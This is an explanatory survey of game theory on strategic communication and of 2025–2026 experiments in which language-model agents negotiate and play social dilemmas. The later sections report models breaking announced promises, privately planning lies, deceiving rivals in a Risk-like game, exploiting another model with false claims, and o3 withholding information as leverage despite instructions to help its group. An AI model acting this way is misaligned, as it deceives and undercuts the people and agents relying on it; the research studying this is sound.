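Credible promises do not guarantee a good result either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which players who intended to play safe preferred their partners to play safe too, so everyone had an incentive to be truthful. Fewer than half of the announcements were for the cooperative move. Honest talk helped players coordinate, but they settled on the safe move, which left both worse off than if they had cooperated.

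Two credible promises can also conflict. Suppose Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests when only one of them speaks. But if they announce different plans, they are no better coordinated than before. Farrell found that cheap talk achieves only partial coordination in games like this, even if the conflict of interest is small.

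People are generally more honest than the theory predicts. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite several experiments in which senders revealed more than was in their interest, while receivers gave biased messages either too much weight or too little. They add that these experiments don't settle what to expect of language models, and that whether models keep their promises needs to be tested separately.

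### Signals a liar would not pay for

A speaker whose words are not credible can sometimes show honesty by doing something that would leave a liar worse off. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s, using education as an example.

Suppose Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. An able Sally gains 2 by persuading the company that she is able, because she gets nothing from the easy job. A less able Sally gains only 1. If either could complete a course that lowers her payoff by 1.5, an able Sally will take it for a net gain of 0.5, but a less able Sally won't, because she would lose 0.5. The company can therefore conclude that anyone who has taken the course is able, even if the course teaches nothing.

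So a signal works if it costs a liar more than the lie would gain, and costs an honest speaker less than being believed is worth. It's better for everyone if the signal also costs the honest speaker less than it costs the liar. If the course costs the able Sally only 0.2 because she finds it easy, she keeps 1.8 of the 2. A trial task can work this way for software agents, since a capable agent may quickly finish a job that would cost an incapable one more than the contract is worth.

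Van Rooij and de Jaegher (2013), in *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents*, find it counterintuitive to treat messages in natural language as costly, because saying "I am reliable" takes no more effort when it is false. Adding a charge for messages can discourage honest speakers. In the stag hunt experiments of *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016), even a small charge greatly reduced the number of messages people sent, although pairs could still cooperate about as often as when messages were free.

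### Verifiable evidence and the meaning of silence

A listener doesn't have to trust a speaker that can prove what it says. The speaker can still withhold information, but a sceptical listener may be able to work out what it is hiding.

van Rooij and de Jaegher describe the argument, which goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a seller's product is equally likely to have quality 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller has a certificate that states the quality, and the buyer will pay whatever it expects the quality to be. If no seller showed the certificate, the buyer would pay 2.5. A seller with quality 4 would then do better to show it. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has quality 3 at most, and pays 2 on average, so a seller with quality 3 will show its certificate too. The buyer then pays silent sellers 1.5, and a seller with quality 2 also prefers to prove it.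 Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking, so the buyer can treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

The argument needs the buyer to know that the seller has a certificate. Suppose instead that half of all sellers never had their product tested and cannot prove this. A silent seller may then be hiding something or may have nothing to show. In equilibrium, sellers with certificates for 3 or 4 show them and those with 1 or 2 keep quiet. The buyer's estimate for a silent seller is

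(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5) / 0.75 = 2.17.

This is above 2, so a seller with quality 2 does better to stay silent, so that buyers can't tell it from the untested sellers. Silence still lowers buyers' estimate of quality, but much less than before.

The reasoning also depends on the buyer knowing what the seller wants, and on the seller being able to prove enough. Van Rooij and de Jaegher discuss a game by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which the speaker sees five coin tosses but can show the listener only two of them. The speaker always wants the listener to act, while the listener wants to act only if at least three coins landed heads. If the listener acts whenever it sees two heads, it makes a mistake in the 10 of 32 possible outcomes that have exactly two heads. The best rule is to act only when shown two heads in a row, which still leads to a mistake in 5 outcomes, or almost one in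 six. In four of those, the only two heads are adjacent. In the fifth, the tosses alternate, starting with heads, so the speaker has three heads but no adjacent pair to show.

Finally, listeners must be sceptical. Van Rooij and de Jaegher point out that the theory predicts nobody can manipulate anybody by being selective, which is plainly untrue in everyday life. They suggest dropping the assumptions that everyone is fully rational and understands the situation in the same way. The language models that accepted rumours based on true but selective fragments were also not sceptical enough. They would have been harder to mislead if they had taken into account why they were getting these fragments and no others.

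### Steering a perfectly rational listener

Even complete scepticism does not protect a listener from a speaker that can choose what information is produced. Frechette (2017) classifies the models in this field by whether the speaker's messages are verifiable and whether the speaker can commit in advance. Cheap talk has neither feature, and disclosure has verifiable messages without commitment. In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker commits to a way of producing information before it knows the result.

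*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, counts both kinds of error equally, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the full outcome.

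With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with a probability of 3/7. These are the results for 100 defendants:

| | Evidence incriminates | Evidence clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
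| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% | |

The judge convicts all 60 defendants whom the evidence incriminates, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She makes no mistake in her reasoning. Half of the incriminated defendants really are guilty, so convicting is as good a choice for her as acquitting. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, but the prosecutor could make the evidence very slightly stronger and lose almost nothing.)

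Bayes' rule guarantees that the judge's beliefs are right on average. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%, the true rate. No investigation could raise that average. But the rule does not restrict how her beliefs are spread around it, so the prosecutor designs the investigation to leave her at exactly 50%, the point at which she convicts, in as many cases as possible. The average stays at 30% because she becomes certain of innocence in the rest, which does not hurt him because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

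The investigation leaves the judge no better or worse off. If she had ignored it and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. By following it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. Only the prosecutor gains from the information. An investigation that always revealed whether the defendant was guilty would have let the judge decide every case correctly.

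A listener with a higher standard of proof is harder to influence. If the judge needed to be 90% sure, the prosecutor could incriminate only about 3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and the conviction rate would fall to 33%. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate this aversion.

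The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior belief that the defendant is guilty. If her prior were 29% and he used the investigation designed for 30%, incriminating evidence would raise her belief to only 48.8%, and she would acquit every defendant. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies how an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior should design the investigation.

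The prosecutor can persuade the judge only because he cannot lie about the result or hide it. If he could report whatever he liked, he would claim to have incriminating evidence in every case, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Having to report honestly raises his conviction rate from 0% to 60%. Likewise, an agent that publishes all its test results may still be steering its audience if it chose the tests. A listener can limit this by choosing the tests itself.

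### Honesty that comes from self-interest

In *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993), Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee asked how honesty could arise between agents, without assuming that speakers tell the truth or that hearers believe them. As in their 2001 paper, a speaker chooses the message with the highest expected payoff, and the hearer models that choice to judge whether the message is likely to be true.

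The two robots from that later paper show how this can give a speaker reason to be honest. R2 can believe R1's message about the point behind the trees because R1 benefits from whatever R2 observes. If R1 instead cared only about its own observations and wanted R2 out of the way, it would send the same message whether or not the point existed, and an R2 that understood this would ignore the message. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is self-signalling only in the first case.

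Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee found that agents should often speak even though the hearer may not believe them, but that in some situations the risk of disbelief makes communication useless. Their agents also need to know less than the players in Crawford and Sobel's model, where both sides know the speaker's bias exactly. Each agent starts from its own uncertain model of the other, which can be wrong. A hearer that misjudges what the speaker wants may trust a liar or ignore an honest warning. A speaker that is honest only out of self-interest will stop when its payoffs change, perhaps without the hearer noticing.

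## How language-model agents behave when they can talk before acting

Theory predicts when a self-interested speaker will keep its word and when a listener should believe it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups had language models play the kinds of games this theory covers and let them send messages before or between moves. The models' honesty and cooperation varied widely from game to game, and the models may not have been self-interested.

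### Are helpful models a fair test?

Most of the agents in these experiments are assistants trained to be helpful. The researchers explain the rules of a game and add an instruction such as "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." This instruction gives the model a role to play, but it may not make the model prefer higher payoffs strongly enough to override its training.

This makes both cooperation and betrayal hard to interpret. A model may cooperate because it has worked out that doing so raises its payoff, or because it tends to be obliging. If it betrays its partner, it may be pursuing its own payoff or doing what its user asked. If it is doing what its user asked, a few different words in the instructions might change its behaviour completely.

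Changing the incentives can show whether agents' behaviour responds to them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with open models over many rounds, with either a fixed partner or changing ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as expected if they cooperated partly to keep a partner's goodwill. The models showed no comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

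Frequent cooperation in such models is therefore weak evidence of how self-interested agents behave. Betrayal is somewhat better evidence, since it at least shows that training did not make the model obliging to everyone. The most informative experiments compare the same model under different payoffs, with and without messages, or before and after further training.

### Promises that the experimenters wrote

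*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for three to five players. In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the player who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. If one of five players switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, its meal is worth 5 more and its share of the bill rises by only 6/5, so it gains 3.8. But each player gets only 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

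In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to give up a small gain or all of them lose heavily. In the El Farol game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go. In the other three games, each player picks a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake, how much to pay into a public fund, or how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes (the weakest-link game).

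Each model read the rules, the action it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, then chose an action. The experimenters wrote all the announcements. They tested every announcement the model could have made in each situation that the others' announcements could create. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of players made almost no difference.

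Shi and his colleagues sorted these departures by their effect on the model and on the group, assuming every other player did what they had announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when it was available.

| Kind of departure | Model's own payoff | Group's result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
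| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

Many win-win departures from an announced action are hardly betrayals. In the weakest-link game, a player gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. If the others do as they announced, keeping its word gives the model 6 − 10 = −4, while dropping to 2 gives it 6 − 4 = 2 and takes nothing from anyone. By contrast, when the group shares the bill, ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one is selfish, because the others help pay for it.

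Some of the sabotage may come from models that promised to volunteer but held back in the hope that somebody else would step in. If nobody else had announced that they would volunteer, holding back is classified as harming everyone, including the model itself.

The models differed most in how often they broke their word for their own gain. In three-player public-fund games, GPT-5 contributed less than it had pledged every time it pledged anything, while Qwen3-30B kept every pledge.

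The overall departure rate of 56.6% looks less damning beside the 66.7% expected of a player that ignored its own announcements. Such a player would still match its announcement by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and one time in six in the three games with six actions, so it would depart from it in 50% and 83% of cases respectively. GPT-5-mini matched these departure rates exactly in every game. Seven of the nine models departed less often, so the announcements seem to have constrained their actions a little.

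Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to judge the models' reasoning in 20,428 of these departures. Most of the models usually broke the promise without mentioning it, which the researchers attribute to unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. This is weak evidence, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and the models had not made the promises themselves. Assigning the announcements gave all nine models the same incentives to break them, but it meant the experiment could not show which promises a model would choose to make, or whether it would keep its own promises more often.

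### Promises that the models wrote themselves

A follow-up experiment let the models write their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, made public announcements in turn, and then acted. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted each of the others.

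When all five agents ran the same model, honesty depended far more on the game than on the model. Claude kept all its announcements in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the weakest-link game and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin's test helps to explain the difference between these last two games. An announced effort in the weakest-link game can be self-committing, because a player does best to match the lowest effort it expects from the others, but a promise to order the cheap dish in the diner's dilemma is never self-committing.

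In the settings where agents broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90% of the broken promises in private, writing down one action to announce and another to take. The models in the first experiment mostly did not mention the broken promise. The prompts probably explain part of this difference, because the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which encourages the agent to consider making them different. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises appeared in its plans, so it seems to have changed its plan after receiving the other agents' messages.

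Agents that broke their promises sometimes still cooperated. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, just below the 3 for full mutual cooperation. GPT-5.2 groups broke nearly as many announcements, but they ended up ordering the expensive dish and got a payoff of 2.

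Honesty did not guarantee cooperation either. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, nearly 90% of the agents announced the cheap dish in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2. The honest players in Manchester had similarly settled on the safe move.

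A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 when grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 when grouped with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, Llama would get 2 for doing the same and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one, so its averages imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements (0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude), and the gap remained after ten rounds.

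Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. This mismatch did little damage in the other games, because a player who followed another's announcement did not transfer part of its own payoff to that player. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's mistake was in how it responded to the others' announcements. It could have ignored them, since the expensive dish is the best response to anything the others do.

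### What messages change in repeated play

Comparing games with and without messages shows how communication affects play. Lorè and colleagues made this comparison with four small open models, which played in pairs for ten rounds. In the games with messages, each agent could send its partner one sentence before each round. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Harmony, and Snowdrift. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck on a blocked road, and each would prefer the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

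The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent that chose at random each round with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time on average, so many of the agents without messages must have been alternating systematically. Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%, and often both partners switched together, even in Harmony. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, cannot produce this pattern, because two tit-for-tat players that start with the same action keep repeating it.

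In Qwen and Granite, messages mainly reduced an unusual tendency to switch between actions. The rate of switching fell by 83 and 74 percentage points in these models, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Messages made behaviour less steady in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. In tests on Qwen, the latest message made the model's choice of next action more certain and its probabilities drift less between rounds.

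The steadier agents also cooperated more. Depending on the game, messages raised the share of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 percentage points and each agent's payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 per round. Lorè and colleagues did not tell the agents when the game would end, so a self-interested agent might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But models that switch away from the cooperative action every other round in Harmony are not calculating what serves them best. More likely, the words influenced their choices directly.

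Talk can also make a bad actor more effective. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma 3 12B one of three characters. Neutral agents wanted only to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents also refused to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead others for their own benefit. The agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which one action in ten was the opposite of what the agent had chosen, so no agent could be sure whether a partner had defected on purpose.

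Messages helped the honest agents recover from these accidents. In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in the sixth round to test another neutral agent. Each then kept punishing the other's last move, and by the twentieth round they had given up on cooperating. In a similar game with messages, both agents defected for two rounds, then one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and they did. Across all games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

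Neutral and benevolent agents almost never promised to cooperate and then defected, while deceptive agents broke 84% of such promises. A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can respond by defecting too. In a simulated population where the types that earned more became more common, messaging caused the deceptive type to die out.

The result was the opposite in a game for four players who share an orchard. In each round a player either harvests apples for itself or cleans up waste, and at least two of the four have to clean to stop the waste building up. These are the payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones:

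| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages. The group's total rose, but the deceptive agent's own take rose by more, so the others together ended up with less. They could punish it only by letting the orchard decay, which would also hurt them. Groups without a deceiver sometimes did slightly worse with messages than without, because too many members cleaned and left apples unpicked.

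Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. The orchard results fit that conclusion, but they come from a single small model, and the agents' dispositions came from prompts. One classifier could not tell from the deceptive agents' private reasoning whether they meant to keep a promise, but another, trained on the model's internal activity, could tell perfectly. The agents meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the sample, so the second result rests on very few honest cases.

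Agents can influence each other without words. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange only ten numbers, with no assigned meaning, before each move. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

All four models mostly sent a few numbers taken from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator. In the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten threes and the selfish agent replied with ten fives. Both then acted as their messages suggested, so the selfish agent had openly announced its intention to defect.

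The numbers also affected the agents that received them. In one-shot games, the receiver's action depended on the message in 21 of 60 testable combinations. This dependence appeared in none of 53 combinations when the researchers replaced the messages with random numbers from an outside source, but in 23 of 57 when they asked the sender only for random numbers. A message can evidently influence its receiver even when the sender has no reason to communicate.

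The effect of communication on cooperation differed from model to model. Two selfish Claude Haiku agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperated 2% of the time when they could write in English and 53% when they could send only numbers. Selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated when they could not communicate, but did so 14% of the time with English. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33% of the time with English and 74% under the other conditions. Cooperation between two cooperative Mistral agents fell from 95% to 59% when the researchers showed them random numbers. Letting agents communicate therefore does not reliably help them cooperate, and preventing them from using words may not stop them signalling.

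### Alliances between rivals

Repeated matrix games leave little room for diplomacy. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game based on the board game Risk, in which four players fight over twelve territories. Each has a secret objective of holding two regions, and only the first to reach its objective wins. On its turn, a player can talk privately with one opponent and send troops to strengthen another player's territory. The rules do not enforce the deals players make.

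Agents running a mixture of Gemini, Grok and GPT models won 22.2% of their games, but an agent's win rate fell to 12.3% when it could not negotiate. Alliances therefore helped agents considerably, even though allies were also competing against each other.

From the same set of starting positions, humans won 41.5% of games and the mixed agents won 22.0%. Humans made simpler deals and gave away much less. They promised to send troops in about one deal in sixteen, while the agents averaged more than one such promise for every three deals. The agents were also quicker to accept a first offer. Helpfulness training could explain this behavior in a competitive game, but generosity alone did not make an agent lose. Gemini 3.1 Pro promised even more support than the other agents and won 44.6% of its games.

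Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed agents. But it also kept more of its agreements, 77.7% compared with 70.2%. An agent that usually keeps its word has more to gain from an occasional lie, though the experiment did not test whether this was why Gemini won.

Telling the mixed agents to bargain harder, or to seek more military support, raised their win rate to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. With the instruction to deceive, the share of negotiations containing deceptive messages rose from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements the agents kept fell only from 71% to 62%. The agents therefore lied selectively, about plans and motives as well as promises.

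These gains came against opponents with ordinary instructions. A deceptive agent profits because its opponents accept what it tells them, and it might gain much less if they had its instructions too. The experiment shows that a sentence in a prompt can change how honest an agent is, and that the other agents did not defend themselves well enough to make dishonesty unprofitable.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

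*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether models help each other when they lose nothing by it, as they should if training had made them obliging to everyone. Groups of ten copies of the same model worked over 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other agents, and a public directory showed who held each piece. Agents lost nothing by asking for information or by sending it, since the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

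A simple program that always asked for what it needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, all from 2025, capability and performance were almost unrelated. The paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less, but this is based on pairs like o3 and o3-mini.

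Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When the system answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for information and use it. When the system made all the requests and the agents had to answer them, o3 reached 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%.

The private reasoning of o3 suggests that it withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts. The agents depended on each other, which can make bargaining sensible, but their instructions gave them a common goal that withholding information could only delay.

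The test is less clear for o3-mini. It answered almost 95% of the requests it received in the ordinary version, so it was not simply unwilling to share. Yet its group's output fell from 50% to 17% of the optimum when the system made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may itself have changed its behaviour.

With a small payment for sharing, o3 largely stopped withholding information. When the sender earned a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it shared, the group's output nearly tripled, to about half of the optimum. Spelling out the best procedure, including the rule to send whatever others requested, raised output by 83%. A self-interested agent would be expected to respond to payment this way, but o3 is a commercial assistant and had explicit instructions to help the group.

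### Before and after training

An assistant can withhold help that it would lose nothing by giving, so helpfulness training does not guarantee cooperation. It is not necessarily the source of cooperation either. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions with the base model, which had only learned to predict text. For each layer, it estimated which action the model favoured in the prisoner's dilemma. In the base model, the probability of cooperating rose to about 99% near the final layers and stayed high. The instruction-trained model also favoured cooperation until the final layer, where it shifted back towards defection. In this model, at least, the cooperative tendency came from the initial training on text, and later training restrained it.

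*Coopshift* (2026) tested a model at several stages of training in five games and found more mixed results. In one-shot decisions, the base model cooperated 55.4% of the time and the version trained on human feedback 55.9%. After a long history of play, the trained version cooperated less than the base model, 38.6% compared with 46.0%. Further reinforcement learning raised its cooperation in that condition by 14.5 percentage points, but also shrank the difference in cooperation between the two ends of the payoff range from 12.6 points to 0.75. Because its cooperation then barely depended on the payoffs, the model was a poor imitation of a self-interested agent.

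A more direct test is to train a model on its own payoff until it acts like a self-interested agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it an above-average reward. Each agent played repeated games against a copy of itself, and its reward was its own score. All the models became greedy in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they started out partly cooperative and gradually came to defect every time.

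One of the games, Trust-and-Split, allowed conversation. Two players divide ten coins in each round. A private draw makes each coin worth 10 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message and then claims a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. When both claim everything, one gets 50 and the other 5, so each averages 27.5 as the roles change. If they report their draws honestly and the player who values the coins less lets the other take all ten, each averages 50.

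The greedy agents told each other the truth about their draws, but neither acted on the information and both claimed all the coins. Training had stopped them from cooperating but not from telling the truth, probably because an agent could no longer gain anything by lying to a partner that always claimed everything.

Training agents on the sum of both scores made them cooperate almost perfectly, but it also left them defenceless. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes what the training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. The method replaces the agent's own advantage with

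own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × own recent advantages,

where β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well lately, the term reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt its partner. The agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad. The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split.

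| Trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The reciprocal agents gave up some of the gains from perfect cooperation in exchange for protection against exploitation. They still took more than their share from partners that always cooperated (44.9 to 37.1). The method is fragile. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and three attempts with a model from another family failed completely. Training each agent also requires information about its partner's rewards, which developers at rival firms might refuse to share.

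An agent can also exploit a partner by shaping its behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to influence how a partner's behaviour changed as it learned. In some games the agents steered the partner into outcomes that favoured themselves, and in others, including a repeated stag hunt, into cooperation that benefited both.

Finally, Piche and colleagues trained new agents to maximize their own scores against opponents that could no longer learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent. In one trick, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because that was the best response to a partner that reciprocated both cooperation and greed.

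## Repeated dealings and reputation

A partner that reciprocates, like the one in Piche and colleagues' last experiment, can affect a self-interested agent's choice only if the two expect to meet again or if somebody else will hear what happened and respond to it.

### How likely the next round must be

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After every round, they play another with probability δ. The first agent uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then always defects. The second agent has to decide whether to exploit the first agent's cooperation by defecting.

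If the second agent always cooperates, its expected total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If it defects now, it gets 4 in this round. It then faces permanent defection, and its best response is to defect too, for 1 per round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which means δ is at least 1/3.

An agent that defects gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 1/3, it can expect half a later round, so the expected loss equals the gain. In the milder dilemma with payoffs 10, 0, 11 and 1, defecting also gains 1 but loses 9 in every later round, so a one-in-ten chance of another round is enough to offset the gain.

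Two agents that both play grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, even if neither cares about the other. The threat is credible because once each agent expects the other to keep defecting, its best response is to defect too. Unlike in a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent's beliefs about its partner matter, because how much it would lose by defecting depends on how the partner would react.

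### One equilibrium among many

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is. If one agent always defects, the other can only lose by cooperating.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than it would from mutual defection.

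Some of these equilibria are very unequal, so repetition can sustain exploitation as well as fair cooperation. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds, but only the second cooperates in even rounds. The first averages about 3.5 per round and the second about 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. If the chance of another round is at least 77%, the second agent does better to accept this pattern than to break it and get 1 per round from then on.

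### A known last round

The argument for cooperating fails if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose they will play ten rounds. In the tenth, no later rounds depend on what they do, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however many there are.

People often cooperate in such games anyway, at least for a while, and earn more by doing so. Kreps and colleagues showed that this can be rational if one player is slightly unsure about the other. Suppose agent A is purely self-interested, but agent B thinks there is a probability q that A can only play tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation.

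If A defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, it reveals that it isn't one, and both defect for the rest of the game. A therefore imitates tit-for-tat for as long as it has enough to lose. B also has reason to cooperate until A first defects. At worst, B gets 0 instead of 1 in a single round, but if A is a tit-for-tat player, B gains 2 per round compared with mutual defection. When q is 10%, this gamble is better than mutual defection if at least five rounds remain.

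Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, and excluding equilibria that are worse for the players than another equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 3 + 5/q rounds remain. When q is 10%, the limit is 53 rounds, so the agents cooperate for roughly the first 950 rounds of a 1,000-round game. The limit is loose, so defection may start much later.

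Even if B knows that A is self-interested, A keeps up the imitation as long as A isn't sure that B knows, and B plays along because both gain from it. But if the doubt is about the other player's payoffs in a single round, and only one player has it, both defect throughout in every equilibrium. If both have it, they may cooperate until near the end or not at all.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model with people and reported that it appeared to predict their behaviour well. Uncertainty about when the game ends can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge, where common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on.

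### Learning what a partner will do

Agents that learn from experience might learn to cooperate. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in a game repeated forever who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and maximise their long-run payoff. If their beliefs do not rule out what the others actually do, the players eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

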